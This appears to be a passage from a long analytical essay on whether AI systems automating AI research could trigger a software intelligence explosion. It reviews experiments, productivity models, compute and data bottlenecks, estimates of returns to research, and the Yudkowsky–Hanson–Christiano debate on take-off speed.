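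The test covers the kind of judgement that is easiest to check, since the next step in a debugging session usually proves right or wrong within hours. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI can sometimes predict better than experts which research ideas will succeed. Making such predictions is closer to choosing a project, but it is still easier than coming up with the ideas.

### Two attempts at a complete paper

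Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested all these skills together. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works on tables of data can detect that new data differ from the old. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credits for experiments, and web access. For each original paper, one of its authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

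Both authors rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses also resembled the human researchers'. But they tested these on small datasets, some synthetic, and dropped them when the first results were poor. They had tried their most ambitious ideas first, so this left them with the weakest. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

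The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. In fifteen rounds, the reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could speed up progress by supplying the reward for training AIs to do better research. Developers could then check the quality of a paper easily, as they can with code. Their experiment cannot show that such a reviewer exists, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well.

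The team had asked twelve colleagues for predictions. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about errors expected the agents to get stuck on ones they couldn't resolve, so even people who study AI research underestimated the agents' engineering ability. The median respondent gave the papers a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's harness, they saw nearly all the same failures. But the sample is only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Blind review avoids those biases but is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The makers of an earlier system, AI Scientist-v2, submitted three of its papers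 to a workshop, and one passed blind review.

Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of a laboratory's progress depends on open-ended questions like these. Anthropic argues that little of it does. It says that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most past progress came from changes that help more at larger scales, which suggests the opposite. If they are right, an AI that excels at small fixes could still miss most of the possible gains in training efficiency.

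### Longer tasks and the limits of measurement

METR's time horizons suggest much faster progress than the two rejected papers do. According to Anthropic, the horizon at 50% reliability rose from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later. A year after that, it was 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. It has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what it can measure with its current tasks.

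A model with a 12-hour horizon fails half of all 12-hour tasks. If a project needs ten such tasks in a row and nobody corrects the failures, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. The horizon also measures performance on tasks with a definite outcome. Opus 4.8, a later model than Opus 4.6, submitted its failed papers with time to spare, so task length was probably not the main problem.

Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. Dates like this depend heavily on the doubling time. The horizon was 12 hours in March 2026 and needs 5.4 doublings to reach 500 hours, about three months of full-time work. It would get there around the end of 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in the spring of 2029 if it doubled every seven.

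### Eight times the code, less than twice the progress

Anthropic's estimate of AI's overall effect on its progress is much lower than its coding figures might suggest. The April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, a technical report that accompanied the model, put the effect "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's pace. According to the card, AI had sped up engineering much more than research judgement. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, shows how engineers can produce eight times as much code without doubling the pace of overall progress.

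A researcher might spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on other work, such as planning and interpreting results. If AI lets her write code eight times as fast and she still codes for 20 hours, she produces eight times as much code but has no more time for the other work. If each project still needs the same amount of other work, she finishes no more projects than before, and each contains eight times as much code. If she instead keeps the amount of code per project the same, each project takes 22.5 hours instead of 40, so she finishes about 1.8 times as many projects but also produces only about 1.8 times as much code.

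Kwa starts from an intermediate case, in which extra code can partly make up for other work:

U = M^β

Here U is the growth in a researcher's output, M is the growth in code, and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, output grows 2.8-fold. Kwa finds that this result barely changes over a wide range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly.

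The result falls if the extra code is less valuable than the old code. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote roughly 1.83 times as many lines of code on tasks for which they could use AI, by Kwa's estimate. Correcting for that reduces an eightfold increase to about 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, researchers' output grows only about 1.8- to 2.1-fold.

People may also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gave this as a reason productivity might not double even if AI wrote 90% of the code. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he notes that some of his METR colleagues disagree.

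Progress also depends on computing power, which AI researchers cannot produce by working faster. Kwa cites a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt that, if computing power stays the same, the pace of progress may be proportional to research labour raised to the power of 0.55. Making researchers 2.8 times as productive would then speed up progress 1.8-fold, and doubling the pace would require making them about 3.5 times as productive.

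Staff give higher estimates of their own output. Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March 2026, and the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such estimates can be badly wrong, as in METR's 2025 trial, where developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

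In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR pointed out that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

METR later examined the question with access to internal evidence in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning. Even with access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. In a separate note on the economics of self-improvement, METR researchers call the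 effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain part of the loop.

### From automated coder to superhuman researcher

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, builds a similar order into its model of take-off. Its first milestone is an automated coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a leading laboratory. A later milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can also replace the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments. Once coding is automated, progress depends mainly on judgement and on the chips available for experiments.

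In the model, judgement multiplies the value of each experiment. A laboratory that chooses twice as well learns as much from 100 experiments as another learns from 200. Judgement is especially valuable when chips are scarce, because choosing better experiments doesn't require more chips.

In such a model, judgement alone can keep progress accelerating if it improves faster than research gets harder. Suppose that after each doubling of software efficiency, the next doubling takes 1.4 times as much research, but the improved AI learns 1.5 times as much from each experiment. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 11.2, and each later one is shorter. If the AI learns only 1.3 times as much, the second doubling takes 12.9 months and progress slows.

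No published measurement settles which case is closer to the truth. Claude's rise from 51% to 64% on Anthropic's test suggests that AI judgement is improving, but we can't calculate from it how much more a laboratory would learn from each experiment.

Anthropic argues that acceleration would continue even if Claude never developed good judgement, because people could spend most of their time setting directions and each person could steer far more work. This arrangement works only while people can make the choices fast enough. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with AI, already generate far more ideas, tools and projects than the company can pursue.

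OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The system it describes would work under human supervision, so the company could meet its target while people still decided which questions to pursue.

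## Why progress in one part stalls without the others

AI will probably learn to improve some parts of model training before others. How much the whole gains then depends on how the parts combine. Cunningham and colleagues work through a case in which training needs two processes whose computing costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency A follows from:

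1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose A₁ and A₂ both start at 1. Each process uses one unit of compute, so the total is two and A is 0.5. If AI makes A₂ ten times as large, that process needs only 0.1 units, the total falls to 1.1, and A rises to 0.91. Another tenfold gain in A₂ brings A to 0.99. However large A₂ becomes, A cannot exceed 1, because the other process still uses one unit.

Meanwhile, improving the neglected process becomes more valuable. Doubling A₁ would have raised A by a third at the start, but raises it by 83% after the tenfold gain in A₂. In the earlier example of three jobs, each job multiplied research speed by a fixed amount. When the resources used by each process add together, that amount depends on what the laboratory has already improved, so the best next step keeps changing.

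### Growth spurts

Progress can accelerate for some time before it stalls. Suppose one process, which AI can improve, takes 100 units of resources at the start, and another, which it can't, takes 1. Four successive tenfold gains in the first process multiply overall efficiency by 9.2, 5.5, 1.8 and 1.09. The early gains make the AI much more capable, so it may find the next one sooner, but the fourth barely helps. Cunningham and colleagues call such an episode a growth spurt. It ends unless AI also starts to improve the part holding back the rest.

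A spurt can also end because the process has little room left to improve. For example, a kernel that already runs at half its maximum speed can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as in making a trained model cheaper to run. They expect less help with new network designs, which take far more resources to test.

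In a METR experiment that looks like a small spurt, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with human contributors suggested that each 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. These results come from a single run, so they are weak evidence. If the pattern is general, though, a laboratory with cheaper AI could run many more agents but would not find many more ways to improve training.

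### When only research ability accelerates

The loop needs AI to be good at improving algorithms, but not at law, medicine or factory work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish "narrow" ability, which feeds back into AI research, from "broad" ability, which determines AI's effect on the economy. Narrow ability could accelerate while broad ability does not.

Suppose the feedback loop has a total strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1, so algorithms improve faster and faster. Suppose also that each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency weakens the effect of further gains on broad ability by 0.3%. The figure for broad ability is then 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9, which is below 1, so broad ability grows more and more slowly even though the algorithms are accelerating.

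A shortage of data could produce this result. Larger models might be enough to surpass people at optimising algorithms, where a program can score each attempt, but not at practical work for which good training data are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. A narrow acceleration would still affect mathematics and software, where work is also easy to check. It could become broad if AI researchers discovered, say, a way to learn from very few examples.

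### People and AI as complementary researchers

Tadepalli uses a similar model for research that people and AI share. He divides AI research into many tasks and assumes that AI can perform a fraction α of them, the automated share, and that people have to do the rest. The total AI labour, X, is running efficiency (the output per unit of compute) multiplied by the available compute, and is measured in human-researcher equivalents. L is the number of human researchers.

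The result also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If σ is 0, it can't do so at all, and research goes only as fast as its most neglected task. If σ is above 1, a laboratory could do without some tasks entirely. Tadepalli assumes a value between 0 and 1, so every task is necessary but extra work elsewhere helps a little. If the laboratory divides its people and compute in the best way, its research capacity R is:

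R = [α^(1/σ) · X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

This is easier to follow when σ is 0.5, because it then has the same form as the sum of costs:

1/R = α²/X + (1−α)²/L

With this value of σ, 1/R is the average of one divided by the work each task receives, taken across all tasks. If the laboratory spreads its AI labour evenly over the automated tasks, each receives X/α, and one divided by that is α/X. Because these tasks are a share α of all tasks, they contribute α²/X to 1/R. The human tasks contribute (1−α)²/L in the same way.

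Both formulas apply when α is at most X/(L+X). Above that, there is so little AI labour per automated task that people have to return to some of those tasks, and capacity is L + X. The table shows the capacity of a laboratory with 100 human researchers when σ is 0.5.

| Automated share | AI labour of 100 | AI labour of 1,000 | AI labour of 10,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 364 | 396 | 400 |
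| 90% | 200 | 1,099 | 5,525 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 200 | 1,100 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 |

Each row shows what happens when only running efficiency improves. If AI can do half the tasks, increasing its labour from 100 to 1,000 raises capacity from 200 to 364. No further increase can take capacity past 400, because people still have to do the other half. In general, this ceiling is L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)).

Each column shows how capacity changes when only the automated share grows. With 1,000 units of AI labour, raising the share from 50% to 90% triples capacity, but going from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing because the same AI labour is spread over more tasks. Capacity cannot exceed L + X, the total supply of human and AI labour.

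### Two conditions for acceleration

Tadepalli combines research capacity with the growth law, in which more research speeds up progress but each discovery makes the next one harder. He assumes that a 1% advance in AI technology raises running efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. With λ and β as in the growth law, he derives two returns to research:

Efficiency returns = λη/β

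Capability returns = λμ/((1−σ)β)

Efficiency returns are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by human tasks doubles for the same increase in research. A software-driven intelligence explosion requires both to exceed 1, because the smaller one determines the long-run pace.

If efficiency returns are 2 and capability returns are 0.8, AI labour multiplies quickly, but the remaining human tasks increasingly hold back progress, which eventually slows. If the figures are reversed, AI can do almost every task, but the number of AI researchers grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty of research.

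In the model, acceleration can continue even though people always keep some of the research tasks, as long as their share shrinks fast enough.

### What the estimates show

Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent growth rates. For efficiency, he averages several published estimates to get a gain of about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first figure by the logarithm of the second gives the efficiency returns of 1.07 mentioned earlier, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

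For the automated share, he starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to computing power. He then estimates how much more research AI can do each time its horizon doubles. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. The median in his simulations is lower, at 2.01, because the ranges he considers for some inputs extend further below his best guesses than above them.

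He ran 200,000 simulations, drawing a value for each uncertain input from its range. Capability returns and efficiency returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Only capability returns did in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations, so if his model is right, running efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

The 49% is a share of simulations, not the probability of an intelligence explosion. It depends on ranges and weights that Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Half the weight in his efficiency estimate goes to the falling price of running models, after he removes the effect of better hardware. Using only that source would raise efficiency returns to 1.36. A sixth of the weight goes to improvements that work equally well at every scale, and using only those would lower the returns to about 0.1.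 The simulations also take the model itself as given, so they don't account for anything the model leaves out.

In this model, an AI that chooses experiments better than any person counts only as a more efficient worker on that task. The model therefore excludes an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement, which the AI Futures Project considers important.

### How fast the human share shrinks

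The high estimate of capability returns relies on Tadepalli's assumption that the lengths of long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which every doubling of length reduces the share of work in still longer tasks by the same proportion. He estimates this reduction at 60%. If AI cannot yet do 50% of the work, one doubling of its time horizon leaves about 20% that it cannot do, and the next leaves 8%.

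This estimate comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Of the 31 tasks that METR expected to take at least eight hours, only five have measured times. METR's tests also have automatic scoring and a clear scope, unlike much real research.

A rough check suggests that the tests overstate how much real research AI can do. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the working time in Tadepalli's sample, and by his fitted curve, tasks longer than 16 hours make up about 12%. A model with a 16-hour horizon, METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview, should therefore be able to do about 88% of the work. Anthropic rated Claude as leading only 26% of its AI research and development in August. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since AI may be able to do work that a company hasn't yet given it. But the gap is large enough to suggest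 that real research includes more long or messy work than the tests do.

The capability condition is still fairly robust. Capability returns fall to about 1.4 under Tadepalli's lowest estimate of how fast the human share shrinks, with his other best guesses unchanged. They also fall to about 1.4 if tasks cannot make up for one another at all. They drop below 1, to about 0.5, only if both assumptions hold.

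Some research tasks might stay permanently out of AI's reach, a possibility the Pareto assumption rules out. Acceleration would then eventually end, but possibly only after a very large increase in research capacity. With σ at 0.5, if people had to do 5% of the tasks forever, research capacity could still reach 400 times that of the human researchers alone. If they had to do 20%, the limit would be 25 times.

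### A fixed stock of chips

Tadepalli asks what would happen if computing power stopped growing, but his growth rates come from years when it grew quickly. He corrects for this when he estimates the automated share. For efficiency, he allows for it only by including in his average the improvements that work at every scale. His best estimate of efficiency returns is only just above 1, so the condition would fail if a fixed stock of chips slowed efficiency progress by as little as 7%.

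Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms are useful only with more training compute. Capability is then:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. If T is 10 and A rises from 1 to 10, capability rises from 10 to 100. After that, better algorithms don't raise capability any further until the lab gets more compute.

They also suggest that this problem may be smaller than past experience implies. Laboratories expected to have more compute every year, so they had good reason to look for methods that work best in large training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have more reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do. Nobody knows how many such methods exist.

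In practice, the stock of chips is still growing, and AI companies can spend income from better AI on more of them. Cunningham and colleagues expect this feedback loop to be slower than the one through software. It could prolong progress after software alone had stalled, but the result would no longer be a purely software-driven explosion.

### Whether better researchers need fewer experiments

Tadepalli counts the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute they need for experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) ranks a shortage of compute among the strongest objections to a software-driven intelligence explosion. But researchers with more time to think can design better experiments, choose among them more carefully, and learn more from small ones.

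*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to measure which effect dominates. It uses 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If laboratories respond to such a change by using far more compute per person, compute and labour can probably replace each other.

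Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, which differs from Tadepalli's elasticity between tasks. When they counted raw compute, they got 2.58, meaning that laboratories use about six times as much compute per person when wages double relative to the price of compute. At that elasticity, labour could largely replace compute, so an explosion would remain possible on a fixed stock of chips.

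Whitfill and Wu then counted how many experiments near the size of the leading models a laboratory could run. The estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value at which labour cannot replace such experiments at all. In that case, an explosion could happen only if past discoveries alone made later progress accelerate, even with a constant number of human researchers. They consider that fairly implausible.

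The estimates conflict because raw compute got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Leading models grew so quickly that the cost of testing an idea near their scale rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, laboratories spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Spending a larger share on an input as it gets cheaper suggests that it can replace other inputs, while doing so as it gets more expensive suggests that other inputs can't replace it.

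Whitfill and Wu had better data for the raw-compute estimate. But if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, and the result changed completely. The raw-compute estimate is also fragile, falling from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1, when they calculated computing prices differently, although they describe the results as qualitatively similar.

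The estimate based on experiments has a worse problem. Laboratories rarely publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one third of the compute used for training. Their count of large experiments is research compute divided by training compute, so this assumption makes the count constant. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

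Fixed compute need not stop progress soon, even if the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research spending and the elasticity is 0.89, unlimited labour could increase effective research about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the increase would be only 50%. Both limits would be higher if laboratories now have a greater shortage of good researchers than of chips, because extra labour would then be worth more.

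Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider an elasticity of exactly 1, with compute again supplying two-thirds of the research input. Doubling AI labour then increases research by only 26%. They find that this assumption cuts returns to research about threefold, to below 1. The same cut would reduce Tadepalli's efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 0.36.

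The most direct way around the problem is to learn more from small experiments. If a laboratory can reliably predict large-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, it can test a thousand times as many ideas with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a one-time gain does not remove the bottleneck, and AI would have to keep getting better at these predictions. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly improve them, but they call the evidence on compute mixed.

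Laboratories could settle much of this by experiment. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to research teams. Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting more cheaply by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### When the data run out

A laboratory with enough researchers and chips may still lack training data. Chan and colleagues report that, if present trends continue, new internet data will appear too slowly after 2028 to keep AI improving even at today's pace.

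How serious a data shortage would be depends on why algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that most of what is counted as algorithmic progress has come from better data. Filtering web text seems to give only a one-time boost, but practice tasks for later training are easier to produce in quantity, and AI might design them itself. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who think most algorithmic progress helps models get more out of the data they already have. If so, better algorithms would ease a data shortage.

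A shortage of data also limits some fields more than others. In mathematics and programming, models can learn from their own successful attempts. Chan and colleagues think AI research shares some of this advantage, since an agent can change a training program and observe the result. Biology may depend more on slow, expensive or unreliable physical experiments. The shortage could therefore hold back broad ability long before it holds back the research loop.

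### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine estimates into a rough test of whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on many benchmarks on one scale. Raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are roughly 15% more efficient. They also estimate the returns to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. With returns of 1, maintaining the pace of progress after a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, each extra point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

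They then compare this threshold with recent experience. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In 2026, Anthropic's research staff said Claude let them produce about four times as much. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

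Even 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate their own gains and research also depends on compute. Kwa's estimate of a 2.5-fold gain in researchers' output would give about 6% per point. The comparison is also inexact because the staff were describing Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, as Ho has estimated, instead of threefold, the returns to research double and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. But the threshold could also be higher, because research inputs may now be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the returns. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

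In the METR note mentioned earlier, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They do not consider the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Cunningham and colleagues think that each point now adds more to research than it used to. If the first eight points each made research 3% more productive, the last eight must have added more than 15% each to produce a fourfold gain overall. In that case, the loop could have passed the threshold recently, even though the average gain is only 9% per point.

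## What the order implies for fast or gradual take-off

Two laboratories can make the same improvements in different orders and reach the same research capacity, one through steady progress and the other through a jump near the end. Tadepalli's formula for research capacity can show how, although he does not use it to compare orders. In this example, which is only an illustration, human labour is 1, AI labour is 10, AI can do half of all research tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline value. The laboratory then has 4.3 times the research capacity of its people alone.

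The laboratory has two improvements to make. One makes AI ten times as efficient to run, which raises AI labour from 10 to 100. The other raises the automated share from 50% to 90%.

| Order | Capacity at the start | After one improvement | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running efficiency first | 4.3 | 5.5 | 68 |
| Automated share first | 4.3 | 11 | 68 |

If efficiency improves first, ten times as much AI labour adds only 27% to capacity, because people still have to do half the tasks. Raising the automated share then multiplies capacity by about 12. If the automated share rises first, capacity grows 2.6-fold, and the efficiency gain then multiplies it by about 6. Anyone watching only research output would be much more surprised in the first case.

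A laboratory that makes both improvements side by side avoids the jump. If it divides each improvement into four steps of equal proportion, capacity rises from 4.3 to 8.9, 18, 35 and then 68, roughly doubling at each step.

A large last step can still take a long time. With AI labour already at 100, capacity rises from 5.5 to 9, 16, 33 and then 68 as the automated share increases by ten percentage points at a time. If each ten points takes a year, capacity nearly doubles each year for four years, whereas if all forty points take three months, the same twelvefold rise is sudden. Progress may also speed up by less than capacity does. With a λ of 0.5 in the growth law, a twelvefold rise in capacity makes progress about 3.5 times as fast.

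### Which order AI research is following

At present, AI research looks more like the case where efficiency comes first. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers, though they think this could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The estimate divides the 10 trillion or so tokens that OpenAI has the computing power to generate each day by the 500,000 or so that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on one benchmark of AI research. It assumes that AI has reached expert level at about today's running costs, and OpenAI would have to divert computing power from its customers to run that many.

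Even the lowest figure, two million, would outnumber a staff of 2,000 human researchers by a thousand to one. At that ratio, the same formula gives a capacity of 5.8 when AI can do half the tasks and 207 when it can do 90%. A laboratory with more AI labour available therefore gains more when the share of tasks AI can do rises.

This is consistent with Tadepalli's finding that running efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because he is describing the long run, in which AI can do nearly every task and progress keeps accelerating only if AI labour keeps multiplying. A laboratory can have more AI labour than it can use today but too little later. His formula also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could keep capacity well below 207.

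### A missing piece or many small gains

Yudkowsky expects something like the late jump. In his view, a project might have nearly everything it needs and see little result until one more piece sets off a chain of improvements. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, he compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in 1942 by stacking layers of graphite and uranium. Each layer brought the reaction closer to sustaining itself, but it kept dying out until the pile was nearly complete, when one more layer, much like the others, was enough to keep it going.

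Burtsev's comparison gives good reason to think a threshold can exist, but weaker reason to think crossing it would be sudden. He calculates how quickly a small gain grows once his reproduction number, which measures whether gains multiply or fade, passes 1. If research becomes 2.7 times as hard each year at the current pace and each turn of the loop takes six months, a small gain takes about 11 years to double at a reproduction number of 1.1 and about nine months at 3. Adding a missing piece therefore causes a fast take-off only if it raises the reproduction number well above 1. Burtsev also points out that a loop just above 1 is hard to tell from ordinary acceleration, so the crossing might go unnoticed for some time.

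The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky online in 2008, expects progress to come from many firms improving many parts. A firm with a better part still depends on others for the rest, so it grows along with its suppliers and rivals. Yudkowsky took the gap between people and chimpanzees as a sign that a small change in design can have enormous effects. Hanson attributed more of that gap to culture, which let people accumulate and share many small discoveries.

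The history of training methods partly supports each of them. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that much of the past gain in training efficiency came from the Transformer alone, which makes progress lumpier than Hanson's account suggests. But the Transformer's advantage grew gradually as laboratories trained larger models. Google published the design in 2017, so its rivals could use it too, and no single winner emerged.

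Yudkowsky's best reply is that a company doesn't have to publish its next discovery, and can copy it within hours to every AI system it uses for research. In 2017 he also cited AlphaGo Zero, which surpassed earlier Go programs without studying any human games, as evidence that one simple method can replace a large stock of accumulated expertise. Hanson doubted that success at a board game is much evidence of how many parts general intelligence needs. Language models have since weakened Hanson's argument, because one kind of network now handles translation, programming and mathematics, which used to need separate tools.

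Hanson could be right that competition will keep any one company from leaving the rest behind, but wrong that the take-off will therefore be slow. As Burtsev's example of two laboratories showed, improvements that pass between firms can sustain growth that neither firm could sustain alone.

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at a task, someone will build a slightly worse one, and people will already be using it. On this view, the laboratory in the illustration would improve both parts side by side, because even a weak version of either is useful. He also argued that the example of chimpanzees does not carry over to AI, because evolution was not selecting them for skill at technology and so did not improve that skill step by step, whereas AI developers select for usefulness all the time.

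Weaker versions have come first. Models suggested single lines of code before they wrote whole programs, and Claude collaborated on much of Anthropic's research before it led any large part of it. But the share it led then rose steeply within six months. Christiano argues that the intermediate stages will exist, but not that they will last long.

The main difficulty for Christiano is that a slightly weaker version of one part can be almost useless to the whole. Suppose a research project has ten steps, and an error in any of them ruins the result. An AI that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 11% of such projects. At 95% it completes 60%, and at 99% it completes 90%. The success rate therefore rises eightfold when reliability at each step rises by less than a quarter. Christiano can answer that people will check the steps in the meantime, as they do at OpenAI, where agents still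 needed help with most of their longer tasks. This keeps progress gradual for as long as people can keep up.

### Whether returns diminish too quickly

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that an intelligence explosion will happen, whatever an AI improves first. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find, that slow-growing inputs hold back the rest, and that such a strong claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have given. One of his examples is the computer chip. Economists found that doubling chip density every two years took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

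This shows that returns diminish, but whether progress accelerates depends on how fast they diminish. In those 43 years, chip density doubled about 21 times while the number of researchers doubled only about four times, so each doubling of research effort brought roughly five doublings of density. If chips had been able to do that research themselves, with nothing else in short supply, progress would have accelerated despite diminishing returns. Five is too high an estimate for AI, because the economists inferred the number of researchers from spending, which also paid for equipment. As Chan and colleagues note, the returns to research, r, are lower if only labour increases.

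Thorstad's objection therefore succeeds against a software-driven explosion if r for AI software is below 1 or soon will be. Most estimates of r compare how fast software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) compares estimates of how long efficiency takes to double in different fields. The doubling time was 16 months for training image recognition systems, 4 months for Go, and 25 days for the video game Dota. For language models, it was about 8 months for training and 3.6 months for the cost of running a model, and the paper settles on 6 months for both. It also cites a survey of algorithms of all kinds, in which nearly half of the families had barely improved in decades. Fast progress in language models therefore doesn't guarantee that whatever replaces them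 will improve as quickly.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from data on computer vision. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* covers several kinds of software, including computer chess. Ho and Whitfill estimate r for language models and for vision in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli collects these results and adds his own.

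| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1 to 4 | Several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Computer vision |
| Epoch AI | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Mainly the cost of running language models |

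Ho and Whitfill's range for language models is the only one entirely above 1, but they consider the data and models behind all such work flawed. Epoch AI says frequent measurements of software progress are uncommon. Chess has unusually good records, but a chess program is a poor stand-in for a system that does research.

Chan and colleagues describe further problems with the estimates of r. Computing power grew over the period, which may make r too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after pretraining, including better harnesses, and this omission would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill count researchers by counting the people who published papers in a field. If neighbouring fields also contributed and grew at a different rate, the estimate is wrong, and nobody can say in which direction without better data.

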